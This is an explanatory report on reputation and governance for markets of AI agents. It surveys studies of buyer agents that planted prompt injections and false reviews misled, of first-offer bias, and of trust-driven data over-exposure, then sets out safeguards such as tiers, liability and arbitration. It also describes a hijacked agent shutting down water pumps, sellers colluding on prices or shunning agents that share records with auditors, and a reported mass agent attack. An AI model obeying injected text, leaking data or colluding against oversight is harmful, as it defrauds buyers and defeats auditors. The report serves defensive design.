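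In one experiment, a business added false claims to its own description, such as an award, invented reviews, "50,000+ satisfied customers", or warnings of food poisoning at its competitors. Other versions of the description contained a prompt injection, which is text disguised as a system instruction, telling the buyer's agent which business to choose.

| Buyer's model | Reaction to the false material |
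|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Little under most tactics |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little under most tactics, some weakness to the stronger prompt injection |
| GPT-4o | Vulnerable to several tactics, especially prompt injection |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Vulnerable to prompt injection, false awards and invented reviews |

With the vulnerable models, prompt injection often sent every payment to the manipulating business. A designer can limit this by storing reputation scores where sellers cannot edit them, and by having ordinary code compute the score and apply the two-thirds threshold before the model sees any seller's text. The model then chooses from a list of sellers that passed, so an invented review cannot add a bad seller to it.

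The order in which proposals arrived strongly affected every model. Buyers chose the first proposal 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4.1 spread its choices most, but among contractors' proposals it still chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first in some conditions. A business's position in the search results mattered much less for the stronger models.

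Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their service. Their test of search positions used three identical businesses, so a buyer lost nothing by taking the first proposal if the proposals were also equally good. Their experiment on the number of search results gives better evidence of harm to buyers. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

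This habit would weaken reputation in the example market. Suppose one seller does good work 70% of the time and answers at once, while another does good work 95% of the time and answers a minute later. Both pass the threshold, but a buyer that takes the first offer expects to gain 0.5 per job instead of 4.25. The better seller also gets no extra orders for its better record. The seller that skimps on every fourth job depends on buyers like these, which accept the first adequate score. Code that collects offers for a fixed period and sorts them by score would remove the advantage of speed.

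### Trust that opens too much

When an agent has a good reputation for one kind of conduct, other agents can become less careful with it in other ways. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi et al., 2025) studied pairs of agents in which one held sensitive information and the other asked for help with a task. For example, a project manager's agent needs the team's total payroll for a budget. The other agent can give just the total, but it may add names, individual salaries and home addresses.

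The researchers set the information holder's trust to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios. They used models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT and Llama families in three software frameworks. Their main measure, the over-exposure rate, is the share of conversations in which the holder revealed more than the task required. Higher trust improved task success but also raised the over-exposure rate, by amounts that differed between systems. Splitting sensitive information among several holders and adding a guardian agent to supervise the exchange each reduced over-exposure.

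The experiment partly builds in its result, because trust acts through two settings that the researchers defined in advance. One controls how strictly the holder checks requests and the other how much detail it gives, so higher trust means weaker checks by design. The study measures how much harm such a setting does and how well the defences work. It does not show that a holder would choose to treat an agent with a good record this way. Testing that would require showing the holder a record and letting it decide how much to reveal.

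Designers still have reason to guard against agents that trust a seller beyond what its score measures. If a seller has done 50 translations well, that is evidence of its skill at translation. A buyer's agent that sends it the company's customer list because its score is 0.98 is relying on ratings that didn't measure whether the seller protects confidential data. A buyer can use scores to decide whom to hire and separate rules to decide what information each job requires.

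### Copies of one model as witnesses

Adding up reports assumes that witnesses make mistakes independently. But agents with different owners may run on the same model, and if they do, they tend to misread the same evidence in the same way.

Suppose nine buyers each get a skimped job, and each has a 30% chance of mistaking it for honest work. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. If all nine run the same software and it gives the same answer to the same evidence, they will all be wrong together 30% of the time. The beta formula then counts nine good reports and gives the seller 10/11, or 0.91, although the nine reports are only as much evidence as one, which would give 0.67.

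Real copies fall between these extremes because their prompts and experiences differ. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation ρ, the average of *n* reports is as precise as that of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, nine copies are worth 1.8 independent witnesses, and a thousand are worth just under 2.

The usual defences don't catch this problem because the witnesses are honest. Each has a separate owner, a real receipt and perhaps a long record of accurate reports, so neither flow limits nor proof of payment will reduce the weight given to its reports. TRAVOS would trust all nine copies after a run of accurate reports, and a seller could then mislead all of them at once with a single wording that fooled the model.

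Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, limit the combined influence of agents that share a model. They study multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer the same question, may revise their answers after discussion, and then combine the answers into one. Reputation decides how much each answer counts. In their example, seven honest agents give the right centre for a circle, and three malicious agents with good records all give the same wrong one. The wrong answer wins if each malicious agent's weight is more than 7/3 times an honest agent's.

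MiniRep adjusts the weights before the answers are combined:

1. It scores each current answer by its agreement with the others, counting agents that share a model as one source, and by the judgement of a small language model.
2. It looks for signs of manipulation in the answer.
3. It adjusts each agent's historical weight up or down according to these signals.
4. It caps the total weight of each group that shares a model, then picks seven of the ten agents and combines their answers.
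5. Only after fixing the final answer does it update the agents' records.

The researchers tested ten agents, three of them malicious, with seven kinds of attack. In some attacks, the malicious agents built up a reputation first. The researchers compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including EigenTrust, the beta formula and a simple majority vote. The table compares it with whichever of these scored best. MATH contains competition problems in mathematics, HumanEval Pro contains programming tasks, and GoEmotions tests whether agents can identify the emotions a text expresses.

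| Task | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| HumanEval Pro | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| GoEmotions, exact answers | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| GoEmotions, partial credit | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

The clear gain is in mathematics, at about 7.5 percentage points with or without an attack. This suggests that much of the gain comes from recognising good answers, perhaps through the small model that checks them, rather than from resisting manipulation. The study compares complete methods, so it does not show how much the cap on shared models contributed. Each dataset had only 100 tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The study also replayed stored answers without any debate, so the results show how to use reputation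 when combining answers, but not how agents behave when they know their reputation is at stake.

Applying a cap also requires knowing which agents share a model. MiniRep assumes that a registry supplies this information, but the Ethereum registries rely on what owners declare, and most agents there have no valid description file. An attacker could declare three copies of one model as three different models. Even if declarations are honest, some dependence between witnesses' errors remains, because different models may have learned from much of the same text. A buyer could estimate the correlation directly by comparing how often two witnesses are both wrong about the same seller with the rate expected if their errors were independent.

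### When the model changes

Results from one model may not hold for another. Ren and colleagues repeated their Prisoner's Dilemma on two other models. With records and gossip, cooperation reached 95% on both Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, close to the 93% on GPT-4o mini. Without them, it was 10% on Qwen3 Plus and 25% on Gemini. RepuNet's effect was similar across these models, but results in the 2024 donor game varied widely between models. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which simulates users, developers and regulators of AI, also warns that the level of trust may depend on the model.

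In the manipulation tests, GPT-4.1 resisted tactics that worked on GPT-4o. Every model version named in these studies is older than the strongest models of 2026, which may resist false reviews even better but may also be better at cheating. A seller that could use its own sales to estimate how many complaints a platform tolerates would stay just below that limit, which the merchants in the study by Yang and colleagues failed to do. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on distributed agent networks, expect agents that can reason to look for loopholes in the rules.

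A more capable seller may therefore behave more as the deterrence calculations predict than an older one would, and exploit any mistake in them more fully. A designer should repeat the tests of detection, wording and last jobs whenever a widely used model changes. With a hundred trial jobs at each setting, the designer can estimate the share of honest work to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to notice a seller that has started to skimp on every other job.

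## Dividing the governance of AI agents between reputation and other institutions

A seller in the example market risks losing future trade worth 36 when it cheats, so reputation cannot deter cheating that gains more than that. Some harms are far more profitable, and others never come to the notice of anyone who could complain. Courts, insurers and access controls have to deal with these. A designer can sort the harms by asking four questions:

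- Is the harm small compared with the wrongdoer's future business?
- Can the victim see it and tell who caused it?
- Do similar deals recur often enough for a record to form?
- Does the wrongdoer have to keep its identity?

Deterrence depends on what the cheat gains, which may be much less than the victim loses. Even a weak reputation penalty would discourage a seller from deleting a client's only copy of a file to save 1 on storage, though the deletion could cost the client 10,000. But an incompetent or hijacked agent does not respond to penalties, and buyers learn to avoid it only after it has harmed somebody. Relying on reputation therefore also requires that a single buyer be able to bear the loss.

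For reputation to work, the victim must also be a customer or someone customers listen to. People harmed by an agent they never hired cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere.

### Four harms compared

| | Poor translation | Leaked customer data | Slow overcharging | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small against future business | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Visible to the victim | Usually, after a delay | Rarely | Seldom | Yes, but too late |
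| Repeated | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Lasting identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Main safeguard | Reputation | Limits on access | Audits that feed reputation | Limits on access and human approval |

A translation seller that passes off a cheap machine draft as careful work gains 5. If half the buyers notice, it expects to lose 18, so cheating is unprofitable. If most buyers cannot read the language and only one in ten finds out, the expected loss falls to 3.6 and cheating becomes profitable. Reputation can still deter cheating if an independent translator checks one job in twenty. This raises the chance of detection to 14.5%, just above the 13.9% needed to make cheating unprofitable. At 10 per check, it adds an average of 0.50 to the cost of each job.

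**Leaked data.** A seller that receives a customer list can do excellent work, earn a good report, and still sell a copy of the list. Suppose the buyer gave the list to five sellers and a leak comes to light one time in ten. If buyers then drop all five, the culprit and each of the four innocent sellers expect to lose 3.6, so stealing is profitable whenever the list sells for more than that. The buyer can put a different invented customer in each copy, so that a message to that customer shows which seller leaked the list. Sending only the fields the job requires is better protection, because no penalty makes the data secret again.

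A seller that bills by usage might overcharge by 0.20 on every job. It gains only 2 over its ten jobs, but an owner running 10,000 such sellers under separate names gains 20,000, and no customer loses enough to bother checking. Catching one padded bill in 180 would deter the seller. If buyers catch only one in 1,000, an auditor that checks one bill in 200 would catch enough of the rest to deter it. The auditor can also add up the small losses and order refunds, which a low reputation score cannot do.

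**Attack on infrastructure.** Suppose a water company gives an agent with 500 good jobs access to its control system, and the agent shuts down the pumps. The company will never hire the agent again, but that penalty is trivial compared with damage that might run to ten million. The agent's owner may not have intended the attack, since instructions hidden in a document could have triggered it. Only measures that prevent the shutdown would help, such as controls that the agent cannot override and a requirement that a person approve the command. The agent's record could help the company decide whom to invite to bid, but should not by itself give the agent control of the pumps.

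### Six ways to rely on another agent

In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, Hu and Rong (2025) sort mechanisms by what one agent relies on when it deals with another. They discuss each mechanism's costs but do not always say who bears them, so the last column of the table adds this for a market of buyers and sellers.

| Model | What the buyer relies on | What it needs | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
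| Brief | A signed credential, such as a licence | An honest issuer that can revoke it quickly | The seller, who pays the issuer |
| Claim | The seller's description of itself | Good faith, or checks later on | Buyers, when the claim is false |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what a program did | A task that can be specified and checked | The seller, in computing time |
| Stake | Money the seller forfeits for misconduct | Someone to determine fault | The seller, in tied-up capital |
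| Reputation | Reports of past conduct | Honest reports, lasting identities and future business | Early victims, and buyers that file reports |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | Knowledge of what is dangerous, and secure barriers | Both sides, in useful work the agent cannot do |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is enough. They would protect high-impact actions with proof and stake, use credentials to establish identity, and add reputation as a further signal. They would not rely on reputation alone, mainly because another party can manipulate an LLM agent in the middle of a job. A good record shows how an agent behaved with the inputs it received, most of which were probably harmless, but it is much weaker evidence of how the agent will respond to a hostile input.

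Proof does not show that the work was good, and a seller could prove that it carried out a harmful instruction. Constraint is the only one of the six that limits the damage regardless of what the agent intends, but it also limits the useful things the agent can do.

Reputation, constraints and stake can make up for one another's weaknesses. Suppose buyers detect half of all cheating, and a seller caught cheating loses future trade worth 36. Reputation then deters any cheating that gains less than 18, so a buyer can use constraints to keep the possible gain from each deal below that figure. When the gain is larger, the seller can stake a deposit that it forfeits if caught. If skimping on a job priced at 100 gains 50, the deposit would have to be 100 to deter it alone, but only 64 when the seller would also lose its future trade. This assumes that the seller cannot return under a new name.

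In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a similar combination but have not yet tested it. Each agent has a separate record for each kind of task, and a client can demand a larger deposit when the evidence is thin. In their example, a client needs an audit of a program that controls $10 million. One agent has succeeded in 92% of 500 debugging jobs, and another in 85% of 30 expert-reviewed security audits. The system sensibly chooses the second agent because of its audit record, but a 15% failure rate would still mean an expected loss of up to $1.5 million if a failed audit exposed the whole sum. A second, independent audit with the same failure rate would reduce this to $225,000. The record helps the client choose an auditor, but the client still needs a second audit or insurance.

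### Who judges the work

In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the work passes. Like stake, it needs someone to decide who was at fault. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agent Commerce Protocol, in which two agents sign their terms, the protocol holds the payment and the finished work, and an evaluator agent decides whether the work meets the terms. The system then releases or returns the money. Mao and colleagues note that this allows trade in tasks that require judgement, but an attacker can now target the evaluator.

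A seller that skimps gains 5, so it could offer the evaluator almost that much for a false verdict. If the evaluator earns 1 per case and expects ten cases in all, its future business is worth 9, and clients would have to detect 56% of its false verdicts to keep it honest. An evaluator that expects 100 cases has future business worth 99, so detecting about 5% is enough. Reputation can therefore work better on evaluators, auditors and insurers than on the sellers they judge, because one evaluator can serve a whole market for years. Relying on one evaluator also concentrates the risk, since a seller that finds a way to fool it can do so in every deal.

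### Matching safeguards to stakes

Hu and Rong set out four tiers:

- **T0** covers reading public data and drafting. Self-descriptions and any available credentials are enough, and reputation may influence which agent gets a request but must not exclude anyone.
- **T1** covers limited changes and small, reversible payments. Agents need signed instructions, narrow permissions and small refundable deposits, and a minimum reputation lifts the limits on newcomers.
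- **T2** covers actions with serious consequences. Each transaction needs proof or agreement among several validators, and the stake or insurance should match the worst possible loss. Reputation may rank the eligible agents but cannot replace the proof.
- **T3** covers critical systems and threats to life. All the mechanisms apply, with human oversight, limits that nobody can override, and insurance held by the organisation.

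If an agent attempts an action that could do more damage than its current tier allows, the platform blocks the action until the agent passes the stronger checks. The water company's agent could therefore read pressure data at T0 but would have to pass the T3 checks before switching off a pump.

The plan is a design argument with no experimental support, and T2 is its weakest part. No program can prove that a translated contract preserves every obligation, so a buyer would have to rely on several validators, which may all miss the same error if they run on the same model. For high-stakes work of this kind, the realistic options are to hire a human expert, probably chosen by reputation, and to insure against the expert's mistakes.

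Existing protocols provide only parts of such a system. Hu and Rong find that Google's Agent2Agent protocol relies mostly on agents' descriptions of themselves and on access controls. The Agent Payments Protocol from Google, PayPal and others carries a signed mandate that shows what the user authorised, but not whether the agent's choice was sensible. Neither protocol standardises reputation or stake. Ethereum's ERC-8004 provides for both, although Xiong and colleagues found no working validation registry.

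### Agent markets and shared failures

Two proposals from 2025 give reputation a supporting role in larger systems. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Alan Chan and colleagues call for shared systems outside the agents that would link actions to agents and users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Reputation needs the links to users, and reputation scores are one way to shape interactions. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues discuss markets in which agents trade with one another and ask how easily the effects of these markets should pass into the human economy. Reputation would be better suited to a market sealed off from the human economy, because deals there could harm fewer outsiders.

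In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues are more concerned about what agents might do together. They divide the dangers into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and warn that similar agents may fail in similar ways. Reputation offers little protection against these dangers, and it can make collusion easier.

Suppose two sellers that split a market agree to charge 14 instead of 10. Each earns 8 per job. A seller that slightly undercuts the other can take both jobs and gain almost 8 once. If the other seller notices and both return to 10, the first loses 4 on every later job, or 36 in total. The agreement therefore holds if each has at least a 22% chance of noticing the other's price cut. Public records of deals, which help buyers catch cheats, would make noticing almost certain. Hiding the recorded prices from other sellers would weaken such agreements,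 but buyers would then find it harder to compare offers.

Reputation works because unreliable sellers risk losing business, and shared failures remove that risk. If 80 of 100 sellers run on one model and a software update makes those 80 unreliable, the other 20 may not have the capacity for all the orders, so many buyers will have to keep hiring unreliable sellers or do without. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, add that one agent's output can become another's instructions or evidence, so an error may spread across several owners' systems before anyone notices it. The agent that gets the bad report may then not be the one that made the mistake. Agents with a common owner can also act together against outsiders. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined a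 single attack the month before.

Limiting how many sellers in a market may depend on one model would reduce this danger. Reputation alone will not produce such a limit, because each buyer chooses the best seller for itself and has no reason to consider how much the market depends on one model.

### Making the principal pay

An agent that cheats loses future trade because of its bad reputation, but it keeps what it gained and the victim is not compensated. Liability makes the principal compensate the victim, so the penalty grows with the harm. Liability also applies when the agent was hijacked or incompetent, which gives the principal a reason to choose and supervise its agents carefully. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its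 own actions.

Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, argue that an agent has no legal existence of its own, so what matters is whose authority it carries and how far that authority extends. They compare agents with hospital doctors, whom patients choose by specialism and record while the hospital bears ultimate responsibility. Similarly, a buyer could use an agent's reputation to select it and sue its principal if the work caused harm. Fisher runs Integra Ledger, a company that provides legal records for such deals, and McCormack runs the American Arbitration Association. Both therefore have a professional interest in a market where agents can take disputes to arbitration, though their distinction between selection and responsibility does not depend on that interest.

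Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, goes further in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He wants every action an agent takes to be traceable to a real person who can withdraw its authority at any time. This would help a victim find someone to sue, but it does not determine who should pay when the model's developer, the company that deployed the agent and the user who instructed it all contributed to the harm. Fisher and McCormack raise this question and say it has no easy precedent.

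The economist Steven Shavell showed in the 1980s that liability also deters less when the wrongdoer cannot afford the damages or is unlikely to be sued. Both problems could be common with AI agents, because an owner can put the agents in a company with almost no assets. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a loss of 10 million, and its owner has assets of 10,000. The expected harm is 100 a year, but the owner expects to pay only 0.10. A safeguard that costs 20 a year and halves the risk would prevent 50 of expected harm but save the owner only 0.05, so the owner won't buy it.

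Compulsory insurance can correct this. A premium that just covers the risk would be 100 without the safeguard and 50 with it, so the owner would save 30 a year after paying for the safeguard. The insurer has to be able to check that the safeguard is working and roughly estimate the risk, which is hard for attacks that have rarely or never happened. One fault in a popular model could also lead to claims on thousands of policies at once.

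Insurance premiums that depend on past claims are a form of reputation. They have an advantage over ratings because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a client, while a careless reviewer usually loses nothing.

### Recourse for a single deal

The Legal Context Protocol, which the American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger launched on 24 June 2026, is an attempt to let agents' principals settle disputes under ordinary law. Google, IBM and Circle are among its founding contributors. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, American law already provides for contracts that electronic agents make without a person reviewing them. What agents often lack is a reliable record of the terms. The protocol supplies one as follows:

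1. The seller publishes its terms and quotes a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that would change if anyone altered a word.
2. The buyer's agent retrieves the terms, computes the fingerprint itself and checks that the two match.
3. If the agent accepts the terms, the fingerprint goes on record with the payment and each side keeps a copy of the text.
4. In a dispute, either side can compute the fingerprint again from its copy and compare it with the one on record.

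The terms can also name the governing law and a procedure for disputes. The Association states that the protocol makes an agreement provable but not enforceable. The protocol also provides no evidence about performance. If a seller promised that a person would check the translation, the record would prove the promise but not that the seller had broken it.

Cost limits arbitration more than lack of evidence does. If a case costs 200, nobody will bring one over a job priced at 10. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, a draft from before the launch, therefore suggests checking the work before payment for large numbers of small deals, holding the money in escrow when a lot is at stake, and using reputation when the two sides deal with each other regularly and the remedy is to end the relationship.

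A market could also arbitrate a random one in 40 small disputes and multiply the award by 40. The average arbitration cost per dispute would fall from 200 to 5, while the expected penalty on a seller that owed 10 would stay at 10. But the seller would have to be able to pay 400, so it would need a deposit or an insurer.

Before the Association's protocol, the IETF (2025) published a draft called the Agentic Dispute Protocol, which was meant to let agents handle disputes in machine-readable form and was due to expire in April 2026. A dispute procedure is of little use to a buyer unless sellers have agreed to it, so its value depends on how many adopt it.

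### Who should keep the scores

A central platform can inspect payments, compare accounts, remove false reports and refund victims, which scattered peers cannot do. Amazon removed many bought reviews, although often too late to protect buyers. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes SAGA, a system in which one trusted provider enforces the rules for all agents. According to the paper, this design is strong within a single organisation's domain but unsuitable for a network with no provider that all members trust.

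A platform that controls the rankings can also use them for its own benefit. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping comparison service above its rivals' in search results, and the European Union's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. A platform can exploit sellers that cannot take their records elsewhere, even without changing the rankings. In the example market, such a seller would pay 11.1 to start again on another platform, so its current platform can raise fees by about 1.1 on each of the seller's ten expected jobs, more than a quarter of the profit, before leaving becomes worthwhile. If the seller could take its record with it, the platform would lose most of this power.

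Chishti and colleagues point out that signing the reports does not solve the problem either, because a signature shows that a report is genuine but does not stop the operator from deleting others. They would put a cryptographic commitment to each report on a blockchain that no participant controls and store the reports themselves elsewhere. Anyone could then see if a report was missing. But a record that nobody can erase also preserves false accusations, and a decentralized market has no one to correct them.

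Governments may set up their own central systems. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes an Estonian plan to give agents digital identities and a Chinese plan for a unified identity framework covering all agents. Such a system would make whitewashing much harder, but it would also let the state exclude an owner from every market at once, possibly for reasons unrelated to trade.

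These functions can be divided among several institutions. One body could register identities, a shared log could hold the reports, and competing services could compute scores from them, so that buyers could leave a service that favoured its own sellers. A separate panel could hear appeals and attach its findings to disputed reports without deleting them. This arrangement costs more than a single platform and responds more slowly to fraud. A single platform might be reasonable for a market in small translations if sellers can take their records with them, but there is more reason to pay for the separation in a market that gives agents access to bank accounts.

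### Harm to people outside the market

Peers enforce the norms they themselves hold. Suppose a buyer hires an agent to write 500 false reviews of a competitor. The agent does the job well and gets an excellent rating, so the reputation system rewards the harm. The competitor can complain, but other buyers looking for the same service will treat the complaint as a recommendation. Larger deposits or better protection against false identities would not help, because the rating is honest and both parties are satisfied.

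Agents could also enforce norms against being supervised. A group of sellers might refuse to deal with any member that gave its records to an auditor, just as sellers might shun a rival for charging 8. Under stern judging, which also penalises dealing with an outcast, even sellers that approved of the audit would have a reason to join the boycott.

Current protocols do little to settle who should decide such norms. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) compares five of them, including Agent2Agent and ERC-8004, and finds that none is meant to specify how agents should make a community's decisions together. Even a fair vote among the agents would leave out the people they harm. Legislatures, regulators and courts therefore have to set the rules that protect outsiders, and they need ways to enforce them that do not depend on customers' approval, such as fining the principal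 or revoking the agent's access.

A regulator could still use the reputation system by adding its own findings to the record of the agent or its principal. Buyers that object to false reviews would then know whom to avoid, but buyers that want false reviews would stop hiring the agent only if the law also penalised them for buying the service.
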